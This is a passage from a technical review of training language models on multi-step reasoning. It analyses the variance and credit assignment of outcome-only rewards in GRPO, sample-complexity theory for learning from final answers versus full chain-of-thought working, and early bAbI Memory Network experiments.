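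Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division to avoid this bias, but this also gives less weight to hard questions on which a single attempt succeeds. Without the division, including an attempt's own reward in its baseline only shrinks the average update, by about 6 per cent for a group of 16.

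The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can change the probabilities and averages over the tokens in each attempt. A token in a 10,000-token attempt therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt with the same advantage. Within an attempt, every token gets the same credit. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this uniform credit as the usual practice in training on checkable answers.

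### Why the update is right on average

In the ten-step example, each step is wrong with probability 0.1 and about 65 per cent of attempts fail. A wrong step always causes failure, so the probability that a particular step in a failed attempt was wrong is

0.1 / 0.65 ≈ 15 per cent.

On average, 8.5 of the ten steps that receive a penalty were right.

Averaging corrects this because successful attempts contain only right steps. After a right first step, the system succeeds 39 per cent of the time. With the average pass rate of 0.35 as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, that step receives 0.65 after a success and −0.35 after a failure. The average is 0.04, which equals the step's advantage. A wrong first step receives −0.35 every time, which is also its advantage.

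The average credit of 0.04 is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.49. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses the same kind of chain, in which one wrong step ruins the attempt. For a right step, the ratio of average credit to standard deviation is

(1 − *p*) √(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

where *p* is the probability of taking that step correctly and *P* is the probability that all later steps succeed. For the first of ten steps the ratio is 0.08. The average credit therefore equals its own standard error only after about 160 attempts that begin with a right step. With fifty steps, this takes about 17,400 attempts. Credit for a wrong step has no such noise, because the attempt always fails.

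The 15 per cent figure assumes that each step is right or wrong regardless of the steps before it. Uesato and colleagues' annotators counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. By that standard, only about 36 per cent of the penalised steps were right, because the first error in a failed attempt comes, on average, between the fourth and fifth steps. The penalties on the steps after the error are still undeserved, because if nothing can repair it, the attempt has already failed and those steps have an advantage of zero.

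### Detecting that one step has improved

Suppose that one of the ten steps improves from 90 per cent reliability to 100 per cent. The pass rate rises from 0.349 to 0.387. To detect the improvement from final verdicts, engineers could run *n* attempts with each version and compare the pass rates. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.349 × 0.651 + 0.387 × 0.613) / *n*) = √(0.464 / *n*).

The rise of 0.039 equals two standard errors when *n* is about 1,240 attempts per version. If the engineers grade the step itself, they compare 0.9 with 1.0, with a standard error of √(0.09 / *n*), so 36 attempts per version are enough.

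A training run doesn't make this comparison explicitly, but its updates have to overcome the same noise before they reliably favour the better step. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the engineers know which step to examine, and that the grades contain no mistakes. If the grader mislabels one step in ten, the number of attempts needed rises from 36 to about 150, which is still an eighth of the number needed with verdicts. An experiment of this size would also miss the target of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching it four times in five takes about twice as many attempts with either kind of signal.

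Grading one known step in each of 36 attempts takes 36 grades per version, while grading all ten steps takes 360. Both are far fewer than 1,240 verdicts, although each grade may take much more work than a verdict.

### Groups without any signal

GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out. The ten-step system hardly ever has this problem, since only about one group of 16 in a thousand contains no success. The fifty-step system has a pass rate of only 0.5 per cent, so the share of groups with no success is

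(1 − 0.00515)¹⁶ ≈ 92 per cent.

On average, the system must make about 200 attempts to produce one group with any signal. Groups of 64 help only partly, because 72 per cent of them still contain no success.

This calculation assumes that every problem has the same pass rate. If pass rates vary, a larger share of groups will contain no success, even with the same average. For example, if one problem in fifty had a pass rate of 26 per cent and the rest had zero, about 98 per cent of groups would contain no success. On easy problems with a pass rate of 99 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no failure. Choosing problems with intermediate pass rates can avoid both kinds of wasted group.

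Sampling steps one at a time does not remove the problem on hard questions. Li proves that, at a point where the chance of success is *V*, the probability of sampling a step that raises it by at least *c* is at most *V*/*c*. If the chance of success is 0.5 per cent, a sampled step has at most a one-in-twenty chance of raising it by at least ten percentage points.

All three calculations also assume that later steps cannot repair an error. The table shows what happens if later steps have a 50% chance of repairing each error.

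| | Ten steps, no repair | Ten steps, half repaired | Fifty steps, no repair | Fifty steps, half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 35% | 60% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Share of steps in failed attempts that were right | 85% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Attempts per version to detect one improved step, from verdicts | 1,240 | 1,900 | 132,000 | 35,500 |
| The same, from step grades | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
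| Groups of 16 without signal | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 92% | 28% |

Repairing errors helps most where success is rare, and cuts the share of fifty-step groups without signal from 92 per cent to 28. In the ten-step system, it makes an improved step harder to detect from verdicts, because an error that later steps often repair has less effect on the answer. When half of all errors are repaired, 42 per cent of successful ten-step attempts contain at least one wrong step, and uniform credit rewards that step along with the others. But a wrong step still lowers the chance of success, so its advantage is negative when averaged over enough attempts.

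### How the noise grows with length

REINFORCE multiplies the single final reward by a sum with one term for each step. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of this sum to a random walk. Each term averages zero, so the terms partly cancel, and the typical length of the sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Its variance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

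Wei and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the squared length of each step's term averages no more than *C*. From this they derive that the variance of the update from one attempt of *H* steps is at most *C* × *H*. Dividing the variance by the squared length of the average update gives the noise scale, which is roughly the number of attempts needed to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. If the true gradient does not shrink as attempts get longer, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to *H*.

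GRPO's noise scale grew nearly in proportion to episode length in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. Each episode ran for 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a reward only at the end. Going from 5 actions to 200, a fortyfold increase, raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 in the pendulum task, a factor of 41, and from 144 to 4,032 in the running task, a factor of 28.

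Their formula also gives the expected cosine between an update and the true gradient. A cosine of 1 means that the update points exactly along the gradient, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. For a method that is right on average, 512 attempts give an expected cosine of about 0.88 at the running task's shorter length and 0.34 at its longer one.

Today's language models make much longer attempts. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Other measurements suggest that 64 turns is typical. *TurnCost* (2026) reports typical lengths of 60 to 134 turns for four combinations of model and agent software. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median was about 40 turns for a smaller model and just over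 70 for a larger one.

If variance grew in proportion to tokens, the 23,000-token attempt would have 46 times the variance of a 500-token solution, and the 131,000-token attempt about 260 times. These figures are rough illustrations. Zhang stresses that variance also depends on the baseline, how the steps' terms correlate, and what kinds of attempts the policy makes, so length alone doesn't determine the multiplier.

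Counting tokens probably overstates the noise in one respect, because tokens that the model was almost certain to write contribute very little. On Li and colleagues' measure, a choice between two equally likely tokens counts 0.5, while a token with a 99 per cent probability counts about 0.0002. Text returned by tools contributes nothing, since the model did not choose it. Unlikely tokens contribute more, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that their terms can be arbitrarily large.

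Wasted steps also add noise. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, the variance from the steps' terms grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps an agent actually takes. Failed or unproductive actions can push that number far above what the task requires.

The number of attempts needed can also grow faster than proportionally, because the true gradient can shrink as steps are added. In the chain example it shrinks quickly, since the pass rate falls with every added step. Going from ten steps to fifty multiplied the attempts needed to measure the first step's credit by about 110, not five. Li shows that the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps, unless each of those steps is almost certain to succeed. On a real task, the growth therefore depends on whether the model can keep its pass rate up as the task gets longer.

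Language-model experiments suggest that longer tasks need larger batches. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with two lightly bootstrapped versions of a critic-based method, which rely less on the critic's intermediate predictions. GRPO caught up at 256 and 1,024 attempts per update on short mathematics problems, but needed 2,048 on multi-turn computer tasks. The two settings also used different models, data and training procedures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. High variance can also destabilise training. Li and colleagues observed models that improved for hundreds of updates, then deteriorated sharply when the size of the gradient surged.

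### What a baseline removes and what it leaves

A baseline removes any reward that all attempts at a problem share. Suppose a checker gave 10 points for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one. Without a baseline, REINFORCE would push up the probability of every attempt by almost the same amount, and the one-point difference would be hard to find in the noise. Subtracting the group mean leaves only the difference and also adjusts for difficulty. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct attempt earns 0.06 if 15 of 16 attempts succeeded and 0.94 if it was the only success.

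A baseline removes less when rewards are already 0 and 1. Without a baseline, the number that multiplies the steps' terms has an average square of *P*, the pass rate. Using *P* as the baseline reduces the average square to *P*(1 − *P*). This is a reduction of 35 per cent for the ten-step system but only 0.5 per cent for the fifty-step one, so a baseline has little effect on the average square for problems that the model almost never solves.

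Subtracting the mean reward can increase the noise, because the variance also depends on the size of each step's term. Suppose each step in the ten-step system has its own adjustable weight. The term for a wrong step is then nine times as large as the term for a right one, because the model considered the wrong step unlikely. Wrong steps occur only in failed attempts. With no baseline, a failed attempt has a reward of zero, so its large terms add nothing to the update. Subtracting the mean of 0.35 includes them again and makes the variance of the update nearly five times as large. The best constant baseline here is about 0.04. If right and wrong steps were equally likely, their terms would be the same size and the mean would be the best baseline.

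Li and colleagues calculate a baseline that gives more weight to attempts with larger terms and can change from token to token. With four attempts per question, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65 per cent fewer tokens. Some of the noise that remains when the baseline is a group mean can therefore be avoided without grading the steps.

Even the best constant baseline does not remove the effects of other steps from a step's credit. When a model works without outside tools, all the variation in its reward comes from its own choices, and Li shows how to divide that variation among the steps. In the ten-step system, the first step accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation, but the 94 per cent from the nine later steps also affects the first step's credit. Tools add variation from causes outside the model, such as a failed connection or a changed web page.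 Separating a step's effect from what happens later requires an estimate of the value partway through the attempt. A learned critic can provide this estimate, and so can resampling the rest of the attempt from that point.

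## Examples needed when the learner never sees the steps: theoretical results

The attempt counts in the previous section came from one family of learning methods, and a better method might need fewer. Learning theorists instead study how many examples any method would need. Most of their results on multi-step reasoning concern supervised learning, where the learner makes no attempts of its own and is given either the right answers alone or an expert's full working. Jia and colleagues prove a separate theorem for models that train on their own attempts and lack only the grades on the steps.

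In the supervised setting, hiding the steps can multiply the number of examples needed by the number of steps, although the increase is much smaller for many kinds of problem. Computation can be a harder obstacle than the number of examples. For some problems, the final answers contain enough information to learn from, but no efficient algorithm can use it unless standard cryptographic assumptions are false.

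### Sample complexity and VC dimension

Suppose a learner must choose from a class of candidate rules, one of which answers every question correctly. The learner sees *m* random questions with their answers and picks any rule that fits them all. The sample complexity is the smallest *m* for which, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of new questions.

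If the class contains *N* rules, a short argument limits this number. A rule that is wrong on more than a share *ε* of questions fits *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is less than *e*^(−*εm*). The probability that any bad rule fits them all is therefore at most *N e*^(−*εm*), and this falls to *δ* when

*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

With 1,000 rules, an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, about 990 examples are enough.

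Many classes contain infinitely many rules, and for these theorists replace ln *N* with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number *d* of yes-or-no questions for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that pass any candidate whose score reaches some cut-off has VC dimension 1. A single score can pass or fail depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off passes the lower of two different scores and fails the higher. When every pattern of answers to *d* questions is possible, the learner cannot infer some answers from the others, so it has to see a good part of them. The sample complexity is of order (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

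### Checking the parts of a system separately

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, applied these ideas to self-driving cars, which must almost never fail. They first considered how many examples it takes to check a finished system. A system with a failure rate of 2*ε* fails once in 1/(2*ε*) examples on average, so telling it apart from one with a failure rate of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples. For a target of one failure in a billion, checking alone takes hundreds of millions of examples.

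Checking the parts separately can take far fewer. A car hits another vehicle only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. Engineers can measure how often the detector misses vehicles anywhere in the picture, which gives them much more data than dangerous moments alone. If the system also has radar, the radar must miss the vehicle too. In general, suppose a failure requires *T* events *z*₁, …, *z*_T to happen together, and that the earlier events raise the probability of each later one by a factor of at most *c*. Then

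P(failure) ≤ *c*^*T* × P(*z*₁) × … × P(*z*_T).

With three events of probability one in a million and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The probabilities come from data. If an event never occurs in *m* examples, its probability is at most 4 ln(1/*δ*)/*m* with confidence 1 − *δ*. If the whole system never fails in a million examples, its failure probability is therefore at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence. If none of three component errors occurs in the same million examples, and *c* is 1.1, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, far below one in a million.

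Almost all of that improvement comes from the assumption about *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect. That is reasonable for those two events, but two sensors can fail for a shared reason, such as heavy spray. If one cause accounts for 1 per cent of the failures of each of three components and disables all three together, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, several billion times the bound. To measure *c* directly, engineers would have to observe joint failures. If two events each have probability one in a million and are nearly independent, observing even one joint failure would take about a trillion examples. Engineers therefore have to base the assumption on knowledge of how the components work.

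The result also depends on redundancy. In a chain of reasoning where any wrong step makes the answer wrong, failure rates add instead of multiplying, and checking each step separately gives no bound below 1/*m*. For a whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure rates of the modules, plus the probability that the car fails even though every module works. They assume that this last term is close to zero, which data on the modules cannot confirm.

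### One rule applied many times

A model of chained reasoning must have each step build on the one before. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, described earlier, uses a rule *f* that adds *T* symbols to a question, one at a time, and the last symbol is the answer. Here the symbols are 0 and 1, and *d* is the VC dimension of the class of one-step rules.

The paper's upper bounds come from counting the strings on which *f* might have to act. A standard result, Sauer's lemma, states that a class of VC dimension *d* can produce at most about (*en*/*d*)^*d* patterns of answers on *n* strings. If the learner sees only final answers, each question could have continued in up to 2^*T* ways, so *m* questions involve up to *m*2^*T* strings. For every pattern of answers to the *m* questions to be possible, the class must satisfy

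2^*m* ≤ (*em*2^*T*/*d*)^*d*.

Taking logarithms shows that *m* can be at most of order *dT*, so the sample complexity grows at most linearly in the number of steps. If the learner sees the full working, it knows which continuation occurred, so only *mT* strings matter. Replacing 2^*T* with *T* reduces the bound to order *d* log *T*.

Some classes need as many examples as the first bound allows. For any *d* and *T*, the paper constructs a class that no learner can reliably learn from fewer than *dT*/2 question-and-answer pairs. For every learner with so few pairs, the class contains a rule on which it has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting at least a quarter of new questions wrong.

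Hanneke and colleagues describe a simple class with the same linear growth. Each rule contains a hidden sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule adds the next bit, and otherwise it adds 0. Suppose the sequence starts with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 random bits, and that a question consists of between one and 1,000 zeros. After 1,000 steps, the answer to a question with *t* zeros is the *t*-th random bit. Each answer reveals one random bit and gives no information about the others. The full working for the same question shows the first *t* random bits, which include the answers to all shorter questions.

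If all question lengths are equally likely, a learner that sees only final answers needs about 3,900 examples to reach an average error of 1 per cent, and this number grows in proportion to *T*. A learner that sees every step needs about 49, because the only bits it doesn't know are those beyond the longest question it has seen. The 49 barely changes if *T* rises from a thousand to a million.

### Why full working can remove the effect of length

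The example illustrates a general theorem. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every class of one-step rules with a finite VC dimension, the number of fully worked examples needed does not depend on *T* at all. Their bound has the form

*m* ≤ (*c*/*ε*) × (log(1/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)),

where *c* depends only on the class.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Each worked solution contains *T* examples of the one-step rule, so *m* solutions contain *mT*. If these were independent, the error rate per step would be around *d*/(*mT*). An answer depends on *T* steps, so its error rate would be around *T* times that, or *d*/*m*. The *T* cancels because a longer solution provides more examples as well as more chances for error.

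Because the steps in one solution aren't independent, the proof instead shows that a small number of worked solutions is enough to reconstruct all the others in the training set. For any weighting of the steps in the training set, there is a group of solutions, with size of order *d*, such that any rule that fits the group is right on at least two-thirds of the total weight. By a theorem from game theory, a majority vote of a few such rules then correctly predicts every step of every training solution. The number of solutions used to build these rules does not depend on *T*. By a classical result, a predictor built from a few examples and correct on all the rest is also likely to be accurate on new questions.

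The improvement over a bound of order *d* log *T* matters more in theory than in practice, because log₂ *T* is only about 10 for a thousand steps, while *c* can grow exponentially with *d* in the proof. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a number of examples proportional to *d* is always enough, but they prove that it is for rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a cut-off.

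When the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow with *T* at almost any rate between constant and linear. Suppose the random bits in the hidden-sequence example can appear only at square-numbered places (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), with zeros everywhere else. Then only about √*T* of the *T* answers are uncertain, and the learner needs on the order of √*T* examples. Choosing other places gives other rates. The construction can match, to within a factor of two, any rate *r*(*T*) that never falls as *T* grows and satisfies *r*(*T*₁ + *T*₂) ≤ *r*(*T*₁) + *r*(*T*₂). The paper also proves that no single number computed from the class of rules can both identify which classes have slower-than-linear growth and bound that growth.

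The linear increase is therefore a worst case, and it cannot continue forever if the number of rules is finite. Applying each of *N* rules *T* times gives at most *N* different ways of answering questions, so the bound with ln *N* holds for any *T*, even when the learner sees only answers.

| Class of rules | Examples needed, answers alone | Examples needed, full working |
|---|---|---|
| *N* rules | order log *N* | order log *N* |
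| VC dimension *d*, same rule at every step | between constant and order *dT* | independent of *T* |
| VC dimension *d*, a different rule at each step | up to order *dT* log *T* | can grow in proportion to *T* |

The last row matters for systems made of separate modules. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so training on one step can help it with the others. A pipeline with a separate module for each step has to learn every module, so it can need more data as the number of modules grows, even if the training examples show every step.

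### Counting labelled steps instead of examples

In these theorems, a worked solution counts as one example. In the hidden-sequence case, 49 worked solutions contain 49,000 symbols, while the answers alone contain 3,900, so the answers would be cheaper if an expert charged by the symbol.

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) count the labelled steps a learner needs to predict the final state of a machine that updates its state each time it reads an input symbol. The learner can request the state after any step, and each request counts as one label. Labelling every step of a *T*-step sequence takes at least order *T* labels. Their algorithm breaks long sequences into shorter ones, learns to solve those, and combines the results. The number of labels it needs grows roughly as 2^√(log *T*), which is slower than any fixed positive power of *T*.

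The method requires the machine's current state to contain everything relevant about its past, so that any stretch of the computation is a complete problem. Free-form reasoning often lacks this property. For example, a line in a mathematical proof may depend on a definition from several pages earlier. Rajaraman and colleagues partly allow for this by letting one state represent a whole block of tokens, but they still exclude models that can look back over everything they have written.

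### How much a worked example is worth

The bounds so far describe how the demand for data grows with the number of steps. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) instead compares the value of one worked example with that of one bare answer. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written working that comes before an answer.

Their measure rests on the observation that a wrong rule can often produce right answers while its working differs from the correct working. For a wrong rule *h*, let *q* be the probability that both its working and its answer match the correct ones on a random question. The information that separates *h* from the correct rule is −ln *q*. The CoT information *I*(*ε*) is the smallest such value among all rules whose answers are wrong on more than a share *ε* of questions. A bad rule then fits *m* worked examples with probability at most *e*^(−*mI*(*ε*)),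 and the earlier argument for *N* rules gives

*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *I*(*ε*).

The only change is that *I*(*ε*) replaces *ε*. For infinite classes, a similar bound changes the rate from order *d*/*ε* to order *d*/*I*(*ε*), up to logarithms, where *d* measures the size of the class.

In the earlier case of 1,000 rules, suppose every rule with more than 1 per cent wrong answers has different working on at least half of all questions. Then *I* is at least ln 2, or 0.69, and 15 worked examples can replace 990 answers. If the working is unrelated to the answer, however, *I* is no larger than the information in the answers alone, and worked examples have no advantage. If each solution began with the complete rule, *I* would be infinite and one example would be enough.

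A matching lower bound shows that the number of examples needed must depend on *I*. If the learner has fewer than ln(1/*δ*)/*I*(*ε*) worked examples, then with probability at least *δ* some rule with an error rate of at least *ε* fits all of them, and no learner could tell it from the correct rule. This bound does not include the size of the class, but a second lower bound does, for the case where the learner sees a noisy copy of the working.

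Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on two small classes. The first was finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and then accept or reject the string. Each worked example listed the states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that worked examples would reduce the number of examples needed to reach zero error by a factor of about 600. In simulations with 500 random data sets of each size, the number fell by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

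The second class applied a weighted threshold to the last eight bits 16 times. For this class, the formula predicted a factor of about six, and the simulations gave about five. Full working helps most when a wrong rule rarely gives a wrong answer, but in this class any rule that gave any wrong answers did so on at least about 5 per cent of questions, so the answers alone were already informative.

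For automata, the advantage of seeing the intermediate states grew rapidly with the length of the string, since a longer run visits more of the machine's transitions. The learner got much of the benefit from the first few states alone, and later states added progressively less. An expert might therefore save a good deal of effort by supplying only part of the working, at least on tasks where the same few operations recur.

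These simulations are a clean test of the formula, but the factor of 600 applies to one randomly chosen automaton and one distribution of strings. The learner also had an advantage over any neural network, because it listed every rule in the class, removed those that conflicted with the data, and picked one of the rest at random. That is possible for a few thousand rules, but for larger classes the time needed to find a suitable rule becomes a separate problem.

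### Enough data but too much computation

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* considers Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with *S* internal states, where *S* corresponds roughly to the length of the program. There are at most (6*S*)^(3*S*) such machines. With 100 states, an error rate of 10 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, the formula for *N* rules gives about 19,000 examples. This is enough whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion, and whether or not the learner sees those steps.

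If the learner sees the full working, each step shows one entry in the machine's table of instructions, and the learner only has to copy the entries. If it sees only the answers, it has to find a program that produces them all, and there is no known practical way to do this. Trying every possible program would take an astronomical amount of time.

The paper proves a hardness result for a much simpler class, in which each step compares a weighted sum of the last *d* bits with a cut-off. This class contains at most 2^(*O*(*d*²)) rules, so on the order of *d*² answers are enough for any *T*. If the learner sees the full working, linear programming, a standard method, finds suitable weights in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under a common assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed error rate below 50 per cent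 from answers alone.

The result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn certain shallow circuits of threshold gates. This would follow from the difficulty of inverting the RSA encryption function, or from several other assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory. The proof shows that repeating a single threshold rule can imitate any such circuit, so an efficient way to learn the repeated rule from its answers would also learn the circuits.

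Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove a positive result for neural networks. Their main example is a parity problem. Each question is a string of *d* bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of half the bits is odd or even. Any wrong guess at the subset, however close, gives the right answer on exactly half of all strings. Gradient-based training, which improves a network by many small adjustments, therefore gets almost no information about which adjustments to make.

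The working gives the parity of the first two bits in the subset, then of the next two, and so on, and combines these results in pairs until it reaches the answer. With *d* = 100 there are about 10²⁹ possible subsets of 50 bits but only 4,950 possible pairs, so each step is easy to learn. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network trained on such working reaches any desired error rate after a polynomial number of updates. On new questions, the network must use its own intermediate results, but its final error rate is at most the sum of its error rates on the separate steps.

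Parity also shows that a task hard for one training method need not be hard for others. Each answer gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination can quickly solve about *d* such equations. Answers alone are therefore enough for an efficient algorithm to find the subset, although gradient-based training does not find it efficiently.

Harder tasks may have no efficient learning algorithm of any kind when only the final answers are given. Wies and colleagues extend their positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the working breaks the computation into enough small steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. Under standard cryptographic or complexity assumptions, these functions include some that no polynomial-time learner can predict appreciably better than chance from answers alone.

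These results concern worst cases and a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task. A pretrained language model may already be able to do most of the steps, which can make the search much easier. The theorems also assume that someone can write out the intermediate steps, which requires already having a method for solving the problem step by step.

### When the answer is easier to learn than the steps

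Including the intermediate steps in each example cannot increase the number of examples the best learner needs, because that learner can ignore them. However, a learner that has to reproduce the steps can do worse than one that uses only the final answers.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* proves that the answer can be trivial even when the step before it is hard to predict. For any *D*, there is a class of one-step rules with VC dimension *D* whose answers after two steps can be learned without training examples. Suppose the first symbol is an arbitrary yes or no for each of *D* questions, and the second is always 0. A learner can give the right answer immediately, but it would have to see a large share of the *D* questions to predict the first symbol.

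Hanneke and colleagues construct a class with infinite VC dimension for which learning to predict the final answer requires no examples when *T* is even. When *T* is odd, no finite number of examples guarantees learning, even if the learner sees every intermediate step. They use this class to justify restricting their main theorems to classes with finite VC dimension.

A more practical difficulty arises when the worked solutions use a method that the learner cannot carry out. Altabaa and colleagues consider a class of rules in which at least one always gives the right answer but none ever reproduces the supplied working. All the rules then score equally badly on the working, so minimising mistakes on it gives the learner no basis for choosing a rule with perfect answers. Training on the answers alone would find a good rule with the usual number of examples.

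Human solutions raise a related problem, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share no lines. But the theorems on full working assume that one fixed rule produces every solution, so each question has exactly one correct working and one correct answer. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case of several correct outputs and note that their methods do not directly extend to it.

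## Experiments that add labels for intermediate steps

The theorems in the previous section mostly describe the best possible learner on the hardest possible task. Experiments can train an actual network on the same task with and without intermediate labels to measure how much the labels help. Early experiments, from 2015 to 2018, used small networks that began with no knowledge of language or images. Labels often reduced the number of examples needed by a large factor. Later researchers reached similar accuracy from answers alone by changing the network or its training, so some of the apparent need for labels came from the networks rather than the tasks.

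### Looking up facts in a story

Weston and colleagues' bAbI tasks are toy reading tasks of 20 types, with either 1,000 or 10,000 training questions for each. Questions of one type require three facts to answer. For example, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple was before the kitchen. A network passes a task if it answers at least 95 per cent of new questions correctly.

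Weston and colleagues used the labels on the supporting facts to train Memory Networks. Sahu (2017), in *Survey of reasoning using Neural Networks*, sets out how the basic version works. It scores every stored sentence *m*_i against the question *q*, picks the best, and then repeats the search with that sentence added to the question:

*o*₁ = the sentence with the highest *s*(*q*, *m*_i)

*o*₂ = the sentence with the highest *s*(*q*, *o*₁, *m*_i).

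At each look-up, training pushes the labelled sentence's score above the others. Picking one sentence is a discrete choice, so gradients from an error in the answer cannot pass back through it, and the labels provide the training signal instead.

The end-to-end network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaces this choice with the weighted blend described earlier. If *m*_i and *c*_i are the lists of numbers that represent a sentence for matching and for content, and *u* represents the question, each look-up computes

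*p*_i = softmax(*u* · *m*_i),  *o* = Σ *p*_i *c*_i,  new *u* = *u* + *o*,

where softmax converts the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. In one story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway. The trained network put 88 per cent of its weight on the first of these sentences at the first look-up, 100 per cent at the second, and then 100 per cent on the move to the hallway. It had found the supporting facts without seeing their labels.

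The table gives error rates on the three-fact task.

| Network | Training signal | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Network, extended version | answers and supporting facts | 0% | 0% |
| Memory Network with guessed facts | answers | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| End-to-end network | answers | 40.3% | 9.3% |
| End-to-end network, trained on all 20 tasks | answers | 21.9% | 6.8% |
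| End-to-end network, larger and non-linear | answers | not reported | 2.1% |

The Memory Network trained with supporting facts needed only 500 questions to pass the task, with 1,500 labelled facts in total. The standard end-to-end network failed the task even after 10,000 questions, so the labels appear to have reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of more than 20.

However, the two networks differed in more than their labels. The network trained with labels made as many look-ups as each question required, read words in groups of three to capture their order, and had a non-linear scoring function. The end-to-end network made a fixed number of look-ups and used mostly linear operations. Its results varied so much between runs that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each version ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

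A Memory Network trained without the labels is a closer comparison. It chose the supporting facts by matching words. The first fact had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share one with the first fact and one with the answer. On the two-fact task, where this rule allows enough look-ups, training on ten times as many questions reduced the network's error only from 42.8 to 39.6 per cent, while the end-to-end network's error fell from 8.3 to 0.3 per cent. Extra answers could replace the labels only in a network that could use errors in its answers to correct its look-ups.

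Labels did little for a network that lacked the necessary steps. The original Memory Network made only two look-ups, and with full labels it answered 20 per cent of the three-fact questions correctly. A standard recurrent network trained only on answers did equally well. On a task that asks for directions between two rooms, the extended Memory Network had an error of 31.9 per cent after training on 10,000 labelled questions. The larger end-to-end network, trained on answers alone, had an error of 2.3 per cent. Weston and colleagues suspected that this path-finding task required a general search procedure, which their network did not have.

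The training procedure mattered as well. In one task, the network must infer the colour of a swan from the colour of another swan. Trained on 1,000 questions, the end-to-end network had an error of 52.1 per cent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then removed the softmax from the look-ups at the start of training and restored it once progress stopped. The error fell to 1.6 per cent with the same questions and no labels, so the answers already contained enough information.

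Better architectures closed much of the remaining gap. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that updates a set of memory cells as it reads. It was the first to pass all 20 tasks when trained on 10,000 answers per task, with an error of 4.1 per cent on the three-fact task. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) reports an average error of 0.66 per cent on that task over ten runs, a more informative figure than the error of the best run.

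Progress was slower on learning from 1,000 answers per task, which *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017) still described as an open research problem. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that applies the same operation repeatedly and decides for each word when to stop. It applied the operation an average of 3.8 times on stories that needed three facts and 2.3 times on those that needed one. With 1,000 answers per task, its average error over all the tasks was 4.55 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the Memory Network that was also given the supporting facts. An ordinary Transformer, which applies a fixed series of different operations, had an error of 15.2 per cent even with 10,000 answers per task, ten times as many.

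### Comparing shapes in an image

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) combined two simple tasks into one. Each image contains three shapes called Pentominoes, and the task is to decide whether all three are of the same kind. The shapes come in ten kinds and may be rotated or doubled in size. Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent.

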